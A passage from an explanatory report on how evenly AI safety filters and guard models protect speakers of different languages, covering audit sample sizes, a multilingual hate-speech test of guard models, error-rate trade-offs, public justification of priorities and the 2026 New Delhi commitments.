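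It is also weak evidence of equal service, because a small test can miss a real difference. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language with a 20% error rate when the others are at 10%. With that many cases, chance alone produces a gap of more than about 9.5 points only one time in 20, and a language at 20% will usually be further than that from the best of the others. Detecting a language at 15% takes about 800 cases per language, because the shortfall is half as large and halving the chance variation requires four times as many cases.

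These numbers apply to each comparison separately. Ten languages, two kinds of error and five types of harm make 100 combinations, which would need 20,000 cases to reveal 10-point shortfalls and 80,000 to reveal 5-point ones. According to Mustafa and Wu, a project covering 28 languages paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt its test messages. At those rates, if a writer produced ten cases an hour, 20,000 cases would cost between $38,000 and $108,000 before anyone checked them. A large developer can afford that but may find it harder to recruit enough qualified people. For example, it took more than 20 institutions to build a hate-speech collection in 15 African languages.

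Sabadin and colleagues also recommend publishing the error rate for the worst-served language, with a margin of error. A developer that has promised a minimum level of protection needs this figure more than the gap between languages.

### Five moderation systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tried the statistics on five open systems: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models (AI models trained to judge whether messages are safe). The guard models were a small and a larger version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, along with PolyGuard. The systems had to distinguish hateful statements that contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults from harmless messages that resembled hate speech, such as replies that quoted hateful remarks to condemn them. Native speakers had written or checked the messages for earlier research.

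The main score is the probability that a system rates a random hateful message as worse than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers compared it with the accuracy of individual native speakers, averaged over hateful and harmless messages. This table gives the guard models' scores in five of the eleven languages.

| Language | Small Qwen3Guard | Larger Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
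|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Systems fell reliably short of native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where the native speakers themselves had called 55% of the harmless messages hateful. These three probably reflect disputed labels more than good software. The fourth, PolyGuard in Dutch, only just avoided falling short.

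The larger Qwen3Guard did much better than the small one in nine languages but barely improved in Arabic and Hindi. This widened the gap between the best and worst languages from 0.20 to 0.29, compared with 0.33 for PolyGuard. A wider gap alone doesn't make an upgrade wrong. Rejecting an upgrade that helps Polish speakers without harming Arabic speakers would be levelling down, because it would deny Polish speakers a benefit and help no one.

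But this upgrade made the filter miss more hate in Arabic and Hindi. At the setting the researchers used, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless messages in every language and missed less hate in nine of them. The share of hate it missed rose from 49.7% to 63.4% in Arabic and from 72.1% to 77.1% in Hindi. A company that replaced the small version with the larger one would have improved its average while leaving Arabic and Hindi speakers with more hate speech. The evidence that larger models widen the gap between languages is thin, because only one of the model families appeared in two sizes.

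Two other results show why a developer needs both error rates. The word list missed every hateful Hindi message because its Hindi entries were in the Devanagari script and the test messages were in Latin letters. It also flagged no harmless Hindi messages, so that error rate alone would make it look perfectly fair. PolyGuard failed Arabic speakers in both ways. It flagged 69.0% of harmless Arabic messages, more than in any other language, and missed 15.9% of the hateful ones, more than in any language but Hindi.

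The permutation test also showed that one gap between languages could be due to chance. The larger Qwen3Guard model's rates of flagging harmless messages differed by 11.2 points between the best and worst languages, but chance alone would have produced a gap of about 11.6. Its gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, so its protection against hate was unequal across languages.

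That expected gap is large because each language had about 140 hateful messages built from only about 20 templates, and a system that misses one version of a template will often miss the others. The researchers therefore shuffled whole templates. Similarly, a developer learns much less from asking a chatbot the same question ten times than from asking it ten different questions.

The trial was a demonstration, not a fair ranking of products. The guard models are meant for screening requests to chatbots, not for moderating hate speech, and the harmful and harmless messages were not the matched pairs the protocol requires. Sabadin and colleagues don't count any of the eleven languages as low-resource, so the gaps may be wider for languages such as Twi.

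### When harm is more common in one language

Even a perfectly measured system can't be equal in every respect if harm is more common in one language than in another. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages in language A are harmful, and a filter misses 20% of those. It catches the other 80. If 80% of the messages it flags are harmful, it flags 100 in all, including 20 of the 900 harmless messages, or 2.2%.

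In language B, 300 of 1,000 messages are harmful. At the same miss rate, the filter catches 240 of them. At the same accuracy, it flags 300 messages in total, including 60 of the 700 harmless ones, or 8.6%. People who write harmless messages in B are almost four times as likely to have one flagged.

Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of scores that American courts used to predict reoffending:

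False alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of messages that are harmful, v is the share of flags that are correct, and m is the share of harmful messages that the filter misses. If p differs between two languages while v and m are the same, the false alarm rates must differ. The only exceptions are a filter that never flags a harmless message and one that catches no harmful messages.

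The developer therefore has to decide which measures to equalise. The first row below describes A, and the others describe different ways to run a filter in B.

| Filter | Harm missed | Harmless messages flagged | Flags that are right | Harmful messages left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 20% | 2.2% | 80% | 20 |
| B, same misses and accuracy of flags | 20% | 8.6% | 80% | 60 |
| B, same misses and false alarms | 20% | 2.2% | 94% | 60 |
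| B, same false alarms and accuracy of flags | 79% | 2.2% | 80% | 238 |
| B, same harm left and accuracy of flags | 6.7% | 10.0% | 80% | 20 |

Equal miss rates and equal false-alarm rates seem the most natural choice if a flag blocks a message. Harmless messages are then equally likely to get through in both languages, and harmful ones are equally likely to be stopped. Flags are more often right in B, but this matters mainly to the reviewers who read them. The objection is that speakers of B still face three times as much harm. A developer committed to equal residual risk could use the last row, which would mean flagging a tenth of B's harmless messages.

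A better classifier makes the choice easier. If flags were right 95% of the time and the filter missed only 5% of harm, the false alarm rates would be 0.6% in A and 2.1% in B. The ratio between them would stay the same, but the difference would shrink from 6.3 percentage points to 1.6.

None of the protocol's eight steps measures how common harm is, so a developer could complete the audit without knowing how much harm remains in each language. It needs that information to divide its effort.

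### What a public justification would contain

A public justification would combine the audit's results with the reasons for the division. This table gives an invented example for conversations about self-harm.

| Part | What the developer might publish |
|---|---|
| Harm estimate | Native speakers judged 400 Burmese conversations and found that ChatBot X handled 31 badly (7.8%, with a margin from 5.5% to 10.8%) |
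| Principle | Bring every language up to the floor, then prevent as many harms as possible |
| Floor | No more than 5% of conversations handled badly in any language |
| Effort | 60 of 100 staff-weeks for languages below the floor, and 40 wherever they prevent most harm |
| Costs | The stricter Burmese setting refuses 3% of harmless questions on the subject, compared with 0.5% in English, and an English improvement will arrive two months late |
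| Consultation | The crisis lines and Burmese-speaking clinicians consulted, and what changed as a result |
| Revision | In six months, or within two weeks of a war, disaster or major model update |

The harm estimate is the hardest part. If serious harm occurs in only one conversation in 1,000, a random sample of 400 will probably contain none. The developer would have to examine more of the conversations that show warning signs, adjust its estimate to account for the extra sampling, and explain the method. It should also list the languages it hasn't tested, even if the entry for them is only "unknown". If it left them out, its record would look better the fewer languages it tested.

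Outsiders can check a floor only if it comes with a number and a rule for deciding whether the developer has met it. In the example, the whole margin of error lies above the 5% limit, so the company can be fairly sure that Burmese is below standard. To be equally sure that it had met the standard, it would need a new test with no more than 11 failures in 400, or 2.8%. With 19 failures, or 4.8%, the test result would be under the limit, but the true failure rate could still be above it.

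Stating the principle behind the budget would prevent another evasion. As the six-unit example showed, people with different principles can support the same budget, so readers can't tell from the budget alone what the company will do when its funds or costs change. If the company has said that the floor comes first, critics can object when it puts English first in its next budget.

Publishing the drawbacks may be the least comfortable part, because English speakers will learn that an improvement will reach them later than it otherwise would have. But a developer that reports only the benefits to Burmese speakers hides the trade-off it is asking people to accept. California's vaccine evaluation had the same flaw, because it counted only the deaths averted in favoured neighbourhoods.

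Publishing results by language could help criminals choose which language to use. A developer therefore has good reason to fix a weakness in fraud or weapons safeguards before announcing it, or to show the figures only to an independent auditor at first. There is little reason to withhold results on self-harm, because people in crisis don't switch languages to find a worse answer.

### Accountability for reasonableness

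Even a complete justification may not persuade people who reject its principle. Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin faced this problem in American health care in the 1990s, when insurers had to decide which treatments to cover. Reasonable people disagreed about how much priority the sickest patients should get and when many small benefits outweigh one large one. Daniels and Sabin doubted that philosophers would settle these questions in time to help. They argued that people who can't agree on a principle might still accept a decision that comes from a fair procedure, and they called their standard for such a procedure "accountability for reasonableness".

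The book *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002) sets out four conditions. The organisation must publish its decisions and the reasons for them. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would consider relevant to meeting varied needs with limited resources. People must be able to challenge a decision, and the organisation must be willing to revise it when new evidence or arguments appear. Voluntary or public regulation must ensure that the organisation meets the first three conditions.

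The relevance condition would rule out some reasons AI companies might have. If a company works on English first because this prevents the most harm, a Burmese speaker might disagree but could see why the reason matters. It would be much harder to defend the choice to her on the grounds that Burmese speakers buy few subscriptions. Members of a health plan share a budget, so what the plan spends on one patient isn't available for another, and keeping costs down serves them all. A free user in Myanmar has no comparable stake in the company's profits. Revenue isn't a factor in the UN rule on severity either. The company could fairly reply that subscriptions pay for its safety work, but while this explains why the total budget is limited, it doesn't justify putting Burmese last.

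Appeals would need to work differently from those in health care, where a patient knows that her insurer has refused a treatment. A Twi speaker doesn't know that a better classifier would have caught her message, so organisations that represent her language community could appeal instead by submitting their own test results. The developer could promise to answer within a month, to avoid delays like the almost four months that Access Now waited for Facebook's reply about Ethiopia.

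Annette Rid argued in 2009 that Daniels had not made clear how following the procedure makes a decision fair, as opposed to legitimate. The criticism applies to AI safeguards too, because one developer could choose to prevent as many harms as possible, another could set a strict floor, and both could satisfy all four conditions. Daniels and Sabin could accept this, since their procedure is meant for cases where reasonable people disagree. A more worrying possibility is that a developer could give respectable reasons for a very lax floor, since the relevance condition tests the kind of reason a company gives much more than the number it chooses.

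Another criticism concerns unequal power among participants. Jennifer Gibson, Douglas Martin and Peter Singer studied how hospitals set priorities and found that some participants had much more influence than others. In 2005 they proposed a fifth condition, that organisations should work to reduce such differences. AI companies have a similar problem. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) says that technology companies consult outside experts only sporadically, and often as an afterthought. A company could reduce the imbalance by paying Burmese-speaking experts for their time, letting them choose some of the tests, and reporting which of their recommendations it rejected and why.

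A company can follow most of this procedure voluntarily, but it can also stop when the results become embarrassing. Bhatia and colleagues therefore want independent evaluations, published results and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. They note that existing access schemes often let companies pick their own evaluators.

### The New Delhi commitments

On 19 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, AI companies promised to improve testing across languages, one of two voluntary pledges in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) count thirteen signatories in *For People, Planet, and Progress*. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the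 eleven, though their models are widely used.

The other pledge was to publish anonymised figures on how people use AI by the next summit, due in Geneva in 2027. On the languages pledge, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the Indian ministry's aim of making AI effective "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases". According to Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, this includes developing tools and benchmarks for underrepresented languages.

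These accounts don't mention a minimum number of languages, a target error rate or a duty to publish results for each language. The pledge also covers how well AI works in general, not only whether it is safe, so a company could plausibly claim to have kept it by testing its model on school mathematics questions in Tamil.

Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell was encouraged that companies had made any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that the outcome left out many dangers discussed at the summit, including those to children. Bhatia and colleagues called the pledge on languages a massive step forward but warned that it could become a box-ticking exercise.

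The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which publishes developers' accounts of their own practices. Reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 will inform its next review. Brookings, an American think tank, found that the framework's format makes reports hard to compare and recommended better verification of what companies submit. The framework is therefore a weak substitute for an audit in which every company must report the same error rates.

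In July, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several signatories, published guidance that cites the commitments. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as serious cyberattacks. Like Sabadin and colleagues, it recommends that companies use native speakers, avoid relying on translated English tests, check AI judges separately in each language, and report results by language instead of as a single score. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because a failure outside English could come from either.

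The brief proposes three tiers of languages. High-priority languages would get full testing, a second tier would get basic testing, and low-resource languages would get a minimum level of safety and some research funding. Tests of deliberate attempts to bypass safeguards would cover more languages, because attackers can use any of them. This is a sensible way to divide limited effort, but the brief gives no figure for the minimum. Facebook's country tiers showed that being assigned to a tier can bring little protection when nobody has specified what protection it includes.

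A company could follow the brief closely and still publish little. Although the brief calls for results by language, its disclosure proposals cover transparency about methods and "aggregate results". Some secrecy is reasonable for weapons, but the brief offers little to users who need protection themselves.

Some signatories have done relevant work. Bhatia and colleagues cite a Microsoft Research survey that found that tests barely cover many languages, including some with millions of speakers. They also describe tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed with community health workers in India. The Asia Group reports that Anthropic is working on locally relevant tests with three Indian organisations. But Anthropic's September safety results pooled all the languages it tested.

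The usage figures due before the Geneva summit could help if companies broke them down by language. Outsiders could then combine them with failure rates to estimate how many people each weakness affects. But the pledge to provide these figures, as described, is meant to inform policy on jobs and skills, so it doesn't oblige a company to report how many people use its chatbot in a particular language, such as Burmese.
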